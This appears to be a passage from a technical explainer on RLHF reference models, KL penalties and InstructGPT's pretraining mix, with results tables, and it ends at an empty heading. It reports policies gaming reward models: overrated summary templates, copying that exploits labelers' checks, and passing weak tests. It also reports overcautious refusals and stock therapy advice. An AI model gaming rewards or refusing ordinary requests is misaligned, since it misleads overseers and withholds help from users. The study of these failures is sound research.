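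Ouyang and colleagues label the reference "SFT" in their training objective, but it differs from the SFT model they evaluate as a baseline. They trained the baseline for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. After the first epoch it became worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but further training improved its reward scores and labelers' ratings, so they chose the final version by reward score. For the reference, they trained GPT-3 for only two epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining data. They chose the learning rate that gave low prediction loss on both the demonstrations and pretraining text.

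This lighter training suits a reference model. A baseline only has to write good responses, but the KL penalty depends on the probabilities the reference gives to every response the policy might try. An overfitted reference gives too little probability to good answers that differ from the ones it has memorized, so the policy would incur a larger KL penalty for writing them. The paper's stated reason for the 10% mixture is simply that it helped the reinforcement learning step.

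To test this choice, the team trained starting models for one or two epochs with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining data, ran reinforcement learning from each, and had people rate the results. Only the 10% mixture stood out, and the final policies did not seem sensitive to these settings.

### Context distillation at Anthropic

Anthropic built its reference starting from a prompt instead of a large set of human demonstrations. The prompt, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), contained 14 fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in all. Two members of the team wrote it without much planning. The assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. When a pretrained model is given the prompt followed by a new question, the most plausible continuation is another answer from the same character.

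A prompt of this length left room for only about 1,500 more of the 8,192 tokens that the model could read at once, and the model had to process the prompt again for each conversation unless engineers set up a way to avoid this.

Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would remove the need for the prompt, but it wouldn't have the same effect as the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. With that list in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list instead trains the model to predict documents that look like the list, so it wouldn't predict 64 at the start of a new document. Similarly, fine-tuning on the conversations trains a model to predict text like them, whereas the team wanted a model that behaves as if the conversations were in its prompt.

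Their solution, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as a model with the prompt. If C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, the loss is

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect ordinary text and put the prompt in front of each piece, followed by a marker that opens a new conversation. Half of the text came from the pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with the answers labeled as the assistant's.
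2. Run the original model, with 52 billion parameters, over this text. At each token after the prompt, store the 50 most probable next tokens and their log-probabilities.
3. Remove the prompt and train the new model on the same text to match the stored probabilities. The loss compares 51 categories per token, one for each stored token and one for all the others together.

Context distillation uses the written text only to provide places at which to compare the two models. Instead of learning to predict the token a person wrote next, as in ordinary supervised training, the new model learns the prompted model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Because the loss is a forward KL, the new model has to give substantial probability to every token that is likely under the prompted model.

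Distillation used about 350 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the pretraining data. The distilled model behaved much like the prompted one. Contractors preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, and the two reduced toxic text by similar amounts. Both also tended to avoid harmful behavior, although the prompt contains no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. The model apparently drew this part of the assistant's character from pretraining.

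In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started all their policies from context-distilled models and measured KL from these starting points. The distilled model wrote the responses in their first dataset of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. They contrast their method with InstructGPT's supervised stage and describe distillation as "much more like simple prompting".

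The description is fair because the procedure adds very little new human writing. Two researchers invented the character that the reference imitates, and a pretrained model extended it by drawing on the rest of its training data. Askell and colleagues saw a risk in this imitation. They wanted a model that is honest about its own abilities, but a prompted model may only present "an honest-seeming facade", for example by implying that it can book a flight.

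### GopherCite's approved samples

DeepMind also made a reference largely from a model's own output. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system based on DeepMind's language model Gopher that supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a source. The team prompted a model with a few examples and had it write answers with quotations. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The team fine-tuned Gopher on the answers that passed both tests, then used the fine-tuned model as the starting policy and the reference.

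This fine-tuning lasted 60 steps of 128 examples each, slightly less than one epoch. The team stopped early to keep the model "as close as possible to the raw language model" and preserve its variety and general abilities. In GopherCite, early stopping thus kept the reference close to the pretrained model, and the KL penalty then kept the policy close to the reference. InstructGPT's 10% of pretraining data probably had a similar effect to the early stopping.

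Preserving variety may have helped when the system wrote many answers and returned the one with the highest reward. On factual questions, raters approved 50% of the fine-tuned model's single answers and 61% of the policy's. With the best of 64 answers, the figures were 80% and 75%, but the test had only 115 questions, so the fine-tuned model's lead could be due to chance. On questions that needed longer explanations, the policy did better in both settings.

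| | Training between pretraining and reinforcement learning | What the reference imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | BookCorpus, then T = 0.7 | Authors of books, with fewer unusual words |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | None, apart from T = 0.7 or 0.5 | Whatever follows "TL;DR:" on the web |
| Stiennon and colleagues | About 117,000 Reddit summaries | Reddit users summarizing their own posts |
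| Ouyang and colleagues | Two epochs of demonstrations with 10% pretraining data | Contractors answering customers' prompts |
| Bai and colleagues | 350 million tokens of context distillation | The assistant in 14 invented conversations |
| *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* | 60 steps on approved samples | A prompted model's better answers |

### How the starting model affected the 2019 summaries

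One experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows how much the starting model can matter. They trained one copy of GPT-2 directly with human feedback, and trained another the same way after fine-tuning it on human-written summaries, using 60,000 labels in each case. The table gives results for Reddit posts first and news articles second. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 summaries from each dataset.

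| | Copied whole sentences | Copied the first three words of the source | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | — | 1.3%, 10.4% | 6, 6 |
| GPT-2 with human feedback | 71%, 98% | 28.3%, 77.6% | 26, 29 |
| Supervised model | — | 1.5%, 9.4% | 8, 19 |
| Supervised model with human feedback | 6%, 30% | 7.9%, 16.6% | 11, 20 |

The policy that started from GPT-2 copied almost all of its sentences from the article, while the one that started from the supervised model mostly wrote its own. Copying made it easy to be accurate, since a sentence from the article usually stays true in the summary. The policy that started from the supervised model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining facts that did not belong together.

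Labelers preferred the copier to the supervised policy in 80% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74% on news articles. They had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. The supervised policy scored higher on both datasets by an automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with human-written summaries. Starting from human examples kept the policy closer to how people summarize and further from what the labelers rewarded. This limited its use of the labelers' shortcut but left it with far more factual errors than the copier.

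Before human feedback, GPT-2 and the supervised model copied the first three words of a source about equally often, but afterward their rates differed by a factor of more than three. These figures don't support the obvious explanation that the supervised model copied less to begin with, leaving reinforcement learning less copying to strengthen. GPT-2 might have been more likely to continue a copied opening to the end of the sentence, which would have earned the full reward for accuracy, but the figures for opening words alone can't confirm this.

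The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the starting point from that of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues describe their method as starting the policy at the reference, and they don't state a different reference for the supervised runs. If the supervised model was the reference there too, the policy began further from systematic copying and its KL penalty was also measured against a different model. These policies probably stopped short of their optimum, as on the sentiment task, so the starting point alone could have mattered. Labelers also rated new output from the policies during training, so the two reward models probably learned from different summaries. A cleaner test would start one policy from the supervised model with GPT-2 as the reference, and another from GPT-2 with the supervised model as the reference.

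InstructGPT's comparison of starting models found much smaller effects than the 2019 comparison, but its models were also much more alike. All had trained on the same contractors' demonstrations and differed only in the number of epochs and the share of pretraining text. In 2019, only one of the two starting models had seen examples of the task.

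## How strong the penalty was and what it prevented

The adaptive controller of 2019 varied β to hold the policy at a fixed distance from the reference. The large RLHF projects of the next three years kept β constant, so the final KL was an outcome of training that the teams could measure. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their summarizers, Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues used 0.001 for Anthropic's assistant.

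A constant β probably became more practical because the reward's unit changed. Ziegler and colleagues had rescaled their reward to a variance of 1, so its unit depended on how much the reference model's samples varied. In the later projects, the reward stayed in the reward model's own unit, the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to another. At a β of 0.05, 20 nats of drift therefore always cancel one unit of reward, which corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1. The controller had also made training runs comparable, which mattered less once a team could train policies at several distances from the reference model and have people judge each one.

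### Overoptimization in the 2020 summaries

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so a policy trained against it for long enough can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Overoptimization is when the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different values of the KL penalty coefficient β against an earlier version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with those written by Reddit users. They used the reward model's scores to predict how often labelers would prefer each policy's summaries, and compared this with the actual rate.

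Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization. As the policies moved further from the reference, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual preference fell. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so summaries with a higher predicted preference tended to be worse. The decline began somewhere below 250 nats, the KL of an overoptimized policy whose summaries the paper prints.

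One of these summaries describes a man who wants to take up gymnastics: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Others begin with an employee, a roommate, a landlord or a girlfriend who also "stubbornly" does something. Nearly all contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the misspelling "thoghtwise", and they end with a demand for change, a string of swear words and "pls". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. The policy had learned a template that the reward model overrated, and filled it with details from each post.

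The summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so 250 nats is at least 5.2 nats per token, more than ten times the controller's targets in 2019. A typical token was therefore about 180 times as probable under this policy as under the reference. At the β of 0.05 the team chose for its main runs, a drift of 250 nats would subtract 12.5 units of reward. To offset that, the template would need odds of about 270,000 to 1 over an ordinary summary under the reward model.

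The template also shows a more ordinary bias toward long summaries, which the team found even in its larger final reward model. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

The same paper also tested whether a summary's probability under the supervised model (the reference) predicted which of two summaries a labeler would prefer. For pairs written by the trained policies, it did no better than chance, while the reward model was right 62% of the time. The KL penalty kept the policy away from text like the gymnastics summary, but among the summaries that the trained policies actually wrote, higher probability under the reference did not indicate a better summary.

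### InstructGPT's range of useful values

Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the responses of models trained with different values of β. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

A β of 2 did poorly because a gain of one unit of reward offsets the penalty for only half a nat of drift, so the policy stays almost where it started. A β of 2 also did not restore the scores that InstructGPT had lost on academic benchmarks. With a β of 0, nothing in the reward opposes drift, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors for the whole run of 256,000 responses.

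All these models also trained on pretraining text, so that second anchor did not make the KL penalty redundant.

Even the best values of β allow a lot of drift in principle. At β = 0.02, the multiplier exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimal policy becomes exp(50r). If one response scores one unit higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. The optimal policy would therefore write almost only the highest-scoring responses within its reach. InstructGPT did not behave that way, which suggests that the length of training, as well as the penalty, limited its drift.

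### Anthropic's much smaller coefficient

Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient, λ_KL, to 0.001. They reported that KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted at most about 0.1 from the reward. They expected it to have a very minor effect during most of training and wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Anthropic compared its models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. One unit of reward equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so the penalty at 100 nats is worth about 17 points. A model with a 17-point lead wins 52.5% of comparisons.

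Overoptimization still occurred in these runs. To detect it without collecting new human labels, the team split its comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. Both scores should rise if the policy was improving, but the second should lag if the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first reward model. The scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The test probably understates the problem, because two reward models built in the same way can share the same errors, as the paper acknowledges.

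As a more direct check, crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy from different points in training. The policy improved, but its Elo scores did not match the reward model's predictions.

Earlier in the project, overoptimization took a form that a KL penalty would have done little to stop. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team concluded that it had overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness. Harmlessness scores are easy to raise because "I can't answer that" is usually enough. Advice to seek professional help is fluent, ordinary text to which the reference model probably assigned fairly high probability, so a policy could repeat it without raising the KL much. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness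 prompts. It addressed unreliable high scores mainly by retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons.

### Comparing the coefficients

The fiftyfold drop in β over two years, from 0.05 to 0.001, is misleading because KL adds up over the tokens of a response, while the reward model scores the whole response once. If two policies drift equally far per token, the one that writes longer responses receives a larger total penalty at the same β.

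The table shows the penalty for a drift of 0.1 nats per token. The figures for the summaries use the maximum length, and those for the two assistants are based on an assumed length of 200 tokens for a medium-sized answer.

| | β | Tokens | KL at 0.1 nats per token | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news | 0.1 | 75 | 7.5 | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit | 0.03 | 75 | 7.5 | 0.23 standard deviations |
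| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | 48 | 4.8 | 0.24 units of log odds |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | 200 | 20 | 0.40 units of log odds |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | 200 | 20 | 0.02 units of log odds |

InstructGPT's β is less than half that of the 2020 summarizers, but its responses could be much longer. For the same drift per token, its penalty on any response over 120 tokens is larger than the summarizers' penalty on a full-length summary. At InstructGPT's limit of 1,000 tokens, the penalty reaches 2 units. It is therefore not clear that OpenAI loosened the constraint between 2020 and 2022.

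Anthropic's KL penalty was weaker. A response would have to be 2,400 tokens long to incur the same penalty as a 48-token summary from the summarization model.

The unit of reward also varies somewhat between projects. When labelers disagree more, a reward model learns smaller differences in score, which makes a given β stronger relative to the reward. Labelers agreed 72% to 73% of the time in both OpenAI projects, so the unit should be about the same in those two. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Noisier labels may have shrunk Anthropic's scores and made its penalty a little stronger than it appears in the table, though a factor of twenty is very unlikely.

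### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during much of training, so a policy had to move about four times as far in KL to double its gain in reward. The relation held for models of different sizes. When the same reward model scored them all, their plots of reward against the square root of KL were roughly parallel lines.

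They explain this by considering a small change δ in the policy's probabilities. The average reward changes by Σ δ(y) · r(y), which is proportional to the size of δ. There is no reason for this sum to be zero, because nobody had optimized the initial policy ρ for this reward. In the KL, the terms proportional to δ cancel because the probabilities must still sum to one, so the leading term is ½ Σ δ(y)²/ρ(y). Doubling a small change therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL.

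The earlier example with a dull, a decent and an excellent response follows this pattern when β is large. At β = 10, the optimal policy gains 0.059 units of reward over the reference at a KL of 0.0030 nats. At β = 5, it gains 0.128 units at 0.0135 nats, which is about twice the gain for a little over four times the KL.

The square-root relation also shows how a constant β limits the distance. Suppose reward grows as 0.3√KL, which would give a policy 3 units at 100 nats. The penalized reward, 0.3√KL − β · KL, is highest where √KL equals 0.3/(2β). The best distance is then 9 nats at β = 0.05, 56 nats at 0.02 and 22,500 nats at 0.001. The 0.3 is illustrative, and the relation would stop holding long before 22,500 nats, but the comparison shows why Anthropic's penalty made so little difference. At 100 nats with β = 0.001, one more nat would still add about 0.015 units of reward, fifteen times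 the 0.001 it would add to the penalty.

Bai and colleagues took the good fit as a sign that most of RLHF stays in the region of small changes. They then used the fit to address whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of the behaviors it already has, a question they call "perhaps ill-defined". They conjecture that training selects among existing behaviors as long as reward remains linear in √KL.

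Bai and colleagues had some support for this from rejection sampling, in which a model writes many responses and a reward model picks the best, so the method only selects from what the model already writes. Stiennon and colleagues had plotted reward against KL for rejection sampling, and Bai and colleagues noticed a similar square-root pattern in that plot.

However, the gain in score can follow a straight line in √KL even when the policy has moved far from the reference model. If the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the closed-form optimum gains exactly s√(2 · KL) at any distance. We would therefore expect a straight line from reweighting in general, so the line is better evidence of selection than of a policy that has barely moved.

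The word "selection" can also mislead at these distances. To reach 100 nats by choosing the best of many samples, the reference model would have to generate about 10⁴⁴ responses for each prompt, so in practice it would never generate the responses that such a policy produces. The conjecture is more plausible for individual tokens. Over a 200-token answer, 100 nats averages half a nat per token, which makes a typical token about 1.6 times as probable as before. The reference model could plausibly have generated each word in its place, even though it would never have generated the whole answer.

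Bai and colleagues also guess, more boldly, that the line is an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL. When scores are normally distributed, the line s√(2 · KL) is such a limit, because it gives the gain of the optimal policy. The guess fails when a few responses are far better than the rest. In the three-response example, the ratio of gain to √KL rises from 1.07 at β = 10 to 1.52 at β = 0.5, so a line fitted to early training would underestimate the gain possible later.

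### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Human judgments are too expensive for a detailed study of overoptimization, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how good the responses were throughout training.

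In these experiments, the gold score rose and then fell as KL increased. With d for √KL, the curve for reinforcement learning fits

gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that the team estimated from the data. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so lost less to overoptimization. The formula puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1 and the return to the starting score at log d = a/b. By the time KL is 7.4 times its value at the peak, the policy has lost everything it gained. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so on this formula a run that lasts 2.7 times too long ends up no better than the model it started from.

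Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. If a proxy's score were just the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the true score, only by less than expected. They prove this for a simple case.

Most of Gao and colleagues' experiments had no KL penalty. In a separate set, they varied the penalty for a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. With or without a penalty, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, but it leveled off sooner with one. They therefore compare the effect to early stopping, since a team could get the same result by training without a penalty and saving the policy at the right moment.

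The penalty raised the proxy score that a policy achieved at a given KL but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between apparent and real quality.

This finding helps reconcile the results from OpenAI and Anthropic. A run of fixed length may pass its best point long before it ends, so InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0 do not show that a policy trained without a penalty must be bad. Anthropic could use a penalty close to zero partly because its largest reward models, at 52 billion parameters, were much harder to exploit than InstructGPT's. Early stopping requires finding the best point, however, and outside a synthetic experiment there is no gold score to identify it. If a penalty makes the KL settle at a suitable value, the timing is less critical.

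Gao and colleagues warn that they had seen evidence that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings of the training algorithm. They also point out that even without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on the size of each update slows the growth of total KL. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why. The experiment therefore compares PPO's limit alone with the same limit plus a penalty, and does not show what would happen with neither.

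The synthetic design also leaves out errors by human labelers, who can prefer a response that only looks good. The gold model is treated as right by definition, so a policy that exploits its labelers this way would show no decline in the experiment.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with openly available models and made it more realistic by flipping a quarter of the gold model's labels, about the rate at which people disagree. With a single proxy reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a β of 0.2. A penalty that strong stops the policy before it has made most of the available gains, so the final policy was significantly worse than it could have been.

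Coste and colleagues had more success with five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. One method used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, and another used the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Alone, these methods reduced overoptimization by PPO but didn't eliminate it. Combined with a β of just 0.01, they prevented it with no notable loss of performance. All five proxies were trained on the same data, so an error in the data could still affect every score. Still, the result shows that the β a team needs depends heavily on how easily a policy can exploit its reward.

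### Recipes without the penalty

By 2026, many recipes for training reasoning models and agents had no penalty for drift from a reference model. Lambert gives several examples in his lecture on regularization. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also shows a run without the penalty (β = 0) that started from the pretrained version of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed steadily while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he describes as healthy.

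The shift to rewards that a program can verify explains much of this. The program applies the same test however unusual the response is, so a penalty for drift mostly slows learning. A policy can still exploit these rewards by passing a badly written test without solving the problem.

Reinforcement learning may also keep a policy fairly close to its starting point without any penalty. Lambert summarizes research which found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, training on a model's own samples tends to reach one with a low KL from the original model. Supervised training on solutions from other sources does not. A policy trained on its own samples can only strengthen responses that it already sometimes produces, which would explain the difference.

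For agents, the more urgent problem is a different kind of drift, between the two copies of the policy that developers usually run to speed up training. One copy, the sampler, writes responses using software built for speed, and the other learns from them. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the sampler may also be several updates old by the time it finishes a long task. PPO and related algorithms correct for these differences by weighting each token by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies. When a token is improbable, a small absolute difference can produce a very large ratio and destabilize training.

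Lambert and his colleagues met this problem in TMax, their recipe for agents that work in a computer's command line. They saw no instability in tasks with fewer than five assistant turns, but it grew worse beyond ten. A small KL penalty toward the reference model made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set β to 0 in the final recipe.

Newer methods act directly on the gap between the sampler and the learning copy. One of them, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates this gap at each token and leaves out the tokens where it is too large. GLM-5 and the Kimi models use similar filters. These rules keep the policy close to the version that generated the current batch of text. Because that version is replaced every few updates, they don't limit how far the policy can eventually move from its starting model.

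## Mixing pretraining gradients into InstructGPT's training

InstructGPT's KL penalty applied only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which came from OpenAI's customers. Labelers liked the resulting policies' responses, but the policies scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, a loss of ability on other tasks from training a model to behave as people want.

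The InstructGPT team worried that an alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by alignment, would give users a reason to choose unaligned models that were better at their tasks. Developers may also avoid an alignment technique that makes their models less capable. To reduce the tax, the team kept training the policy on pretraining text throughout reinforcement learning. They called this method PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" in their paper normally means a model trained with it.

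### The combined objective

PPO-ptx adds one term to the penalized reward. The policy π maximizes

E_(x,y) [ r(x,y) − β · log (π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) ] + γ · E_z [ log π(z) ].

The new term is the log-probability the policy assigns to z, a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The policy doesn't generate any text for this term. The pretraining coefficient γ sets the term's weight and is zero in plain PPO.

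The pretraining term uses forward KL as a second way to limit how far the policy drifts. It needs no reference model because the pretraining text serves as the reference. In effect, the policy continues its pretraining while it learns from the reward model.

Each round of updates worked as follows:

1. The policy wrote responses to 512 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training code split them into eight minibatches of 64.
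2. For each minibatch, the code computed the PPO gradient, which is the change in the model's weights that would most increase the penalized reward.
3. It then computed the gradient for a random sample of pretraining text, multiplied it by γ = 27.8, and added it to the PPO gradient.
4. The sum of the two gradients determined a single update to the weights.

The team used eight pretraining examples for every response, or about two million over a run of 256,000 responses. Using more examples makes the estimate of the pretraining gradient less noisy. At a ratio of four to one, the policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text during training. A ratio of 32 to one gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments but made training several times slower. Eight to one was a compromise that doubled the training time compared with plain PPO. Even so, training the 175-billion-parameter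 PPO-ptx model took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining GPT-3.

Mixing in pretraining text, as PPO-ptx does, also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. In tests with models of 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, every plain PPO run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

### Benchmark scores

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. Few-shot prompts contained several solved examples, and zero-shot prompts contained none. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and those in DROP often require counting or comparing numbers. Their F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

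| | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
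| HellaSwag, zero-shot (accuracy) | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

When the prompt included solved examples, PPO-ptx recovered all of PPO's losses on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of its losses on DROP and translation. It did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most likely continuation of a text. That is close to the pretraining task, which may be why this score rose so much.

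Without examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered less of the lost performance. It still trailed GPT-3 by more than four points on SQuADv2, and on DROP it regained only about two of the 14 points PPO had lost. The supervised baseline, fine-tuned only on labelers' demonstrations, scored almost as low on DROP, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of that loss.

Some of these losses may reflect a change in style. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest group was 25 to 44" is right, but an F1 score that ignores articles would give it 60 out of 100. Labelers reading responses to customers' requests may well prefer full sentences. In few-shot tests, the solved examples show the model that a short answer is wanted, and training on pretraining text gives it practice at continuing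 patterns in a document. This would help explain why PPO-ptx recovered more in those tests, although Ouyang and colleagues did not test the idea.

Adding the pretraining text hardly changed labelers' preferences, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. So the main benefit for OpenAI's customers was on tasks that the labelers' comparisons did not measure.

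Mixing in pretraining text slowed the drop in benchmark scores but did not stop it. In three runs of PPO-ptx on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team doubled the length of training to 512,000 responses. The policy initially scored higher than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, but by the end it scored slightly lower on both.

### Truthfulness and bias

Pretraining text contains people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. TruthfulQA tests models with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues used specially trained models to judge how many answers were true.

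| | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, question-and-answer prompt | 28% | 76% | 71% |
| 175 billion parameters, same prompt with an instruction to avoid myths | 44% | 94% | 61% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, question-and-answer prompt | 31% | 55% | 30% |

The instruction also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. For each of three kinds of prompt, the team measured the share of answers that were true and the share that were both true and informative. At 175 billion parameters, PPO-ptx scored lower than PPO on five of the six measures. The exception was the share of true and informative answers when the model received only the instruction, where PPO-ptx scored 49% and PPO scored 38%.

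The large PPO-ptx model was still more truthful than GPT-3 on all six measures. In the small model, PPO-ptx lost all of PPO's gain in true answers with the question-and-answer prompt. A plausible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that the pretraining term raises the likelihood of whatever people wrote, including their misconceptions, while the reward model favors answers that labelers consider accurate.

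PPO-ptx also returned to near GPT-3's behavior on two tests of bias, CrowS-Pairs and Winogender. Both measure how evenly a model divides its probability between paired sentences that differ in, for example, a person's name or gender. Scores range from 0 bits, when the model puts all its probability on one sentence, to 1 bit for an even split. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 scored 0.410, PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413. On Winogender, the scores were 0.735, 0.618 and 0.737.

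In both tests, PPO had made the model more certain in its choices, and mixing in pretraining text returned that certainty almost exactly to its starting level. The measure doesn't show whether the choices were stereotyped, but the return suggests that pretraining text restores GPT-3's tendencies in general, good or bad. Ouyang and colleagues mention filtering this text as a way to reduce harmful output.

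### Why a stronger KL penalty did not work

Raising β, the KL penalty coefficient, would have been simpler. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team compared this with mixing in pretraining gradients, using DROP and SQuADv2 to track the losses in performance.

They first varied γ. Values of 20 or more recovered the lost scores and only slightly reduced reward on held-out prompts. The best value differed somewhat between tasks, but 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes, and human ratings did not seem to depend much on the exact value.

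The InstructGPT paper also tested a stronger KL penalty without pretraining gradients, setting γ to zero and raising β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover.

One possible reason is that the penalty kept the trained model close to the wrong model. InstructGPT's usual reference had already been trained on labelers' demonstrations, so staying close to it might preserve any drop in ability from that training. But the paper's main text reports similar results with GPT-3 as the reference, and the appendix states that the plotted experiments used GPT-3. The high early scores in the longer PPO-ptx runs also suggest that the starting model still had these abilities. Its demonstration training had been light and included some pretraining text.

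A better explanation is that the KL penalty and the pretraining gradients act on different text. The KL penalty does little to protect abilities that the training prompts rarely exercise, and more than 96% of OpenAI's training data was in English. When labelers sorted a set of customers' prompts by use, only 2.6% were requests to answer from a given text, the task in SQuADv2 and DROP, and translation had no separate category. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of subjects and formats, so a policy that loses an ability is more likely to get worse at predicting some of that text. Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that the distribution of the pretraining data is "critical" for fixing the losses in performance.

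The direction of KL probably matters too. Suppose a token follows a phrase 10% of the time, both in human text and under the reference model, and the policy has made it rarer. The table shows how strongly each direction of KL would push the token's logit back up if both applied to this phrase with the same coefficient.

| Policy's probability for the token | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
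|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 1% | 0.090 | 0.024 |
| 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.005 |

The push from forward KL equals the human frequency of a token minus the policy's probability for it, so it grows as that probability falls. The push from reverse KL is proportional to the policy's probability, so it shrinks instead. PPO also estimates the penalty from the policy's own responses, and a token with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about one in a thousand samples. The KL penalty therefore does little to restore something the policy has nearly stopped producing, even on prompts where the penalty applies.

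Both explanations are inferences from how the two terms work. OpenAI's experiments changed the text and the direction of the KL divergence together, so they cannot show how much each contributed. A team could separate them by applying the usual reverse-KL penalty to the policy's continuations of pretraining text, or by raising the likelihood of GPT-3's own responses to customers' prompts.

### Anthropic's alignment bonus

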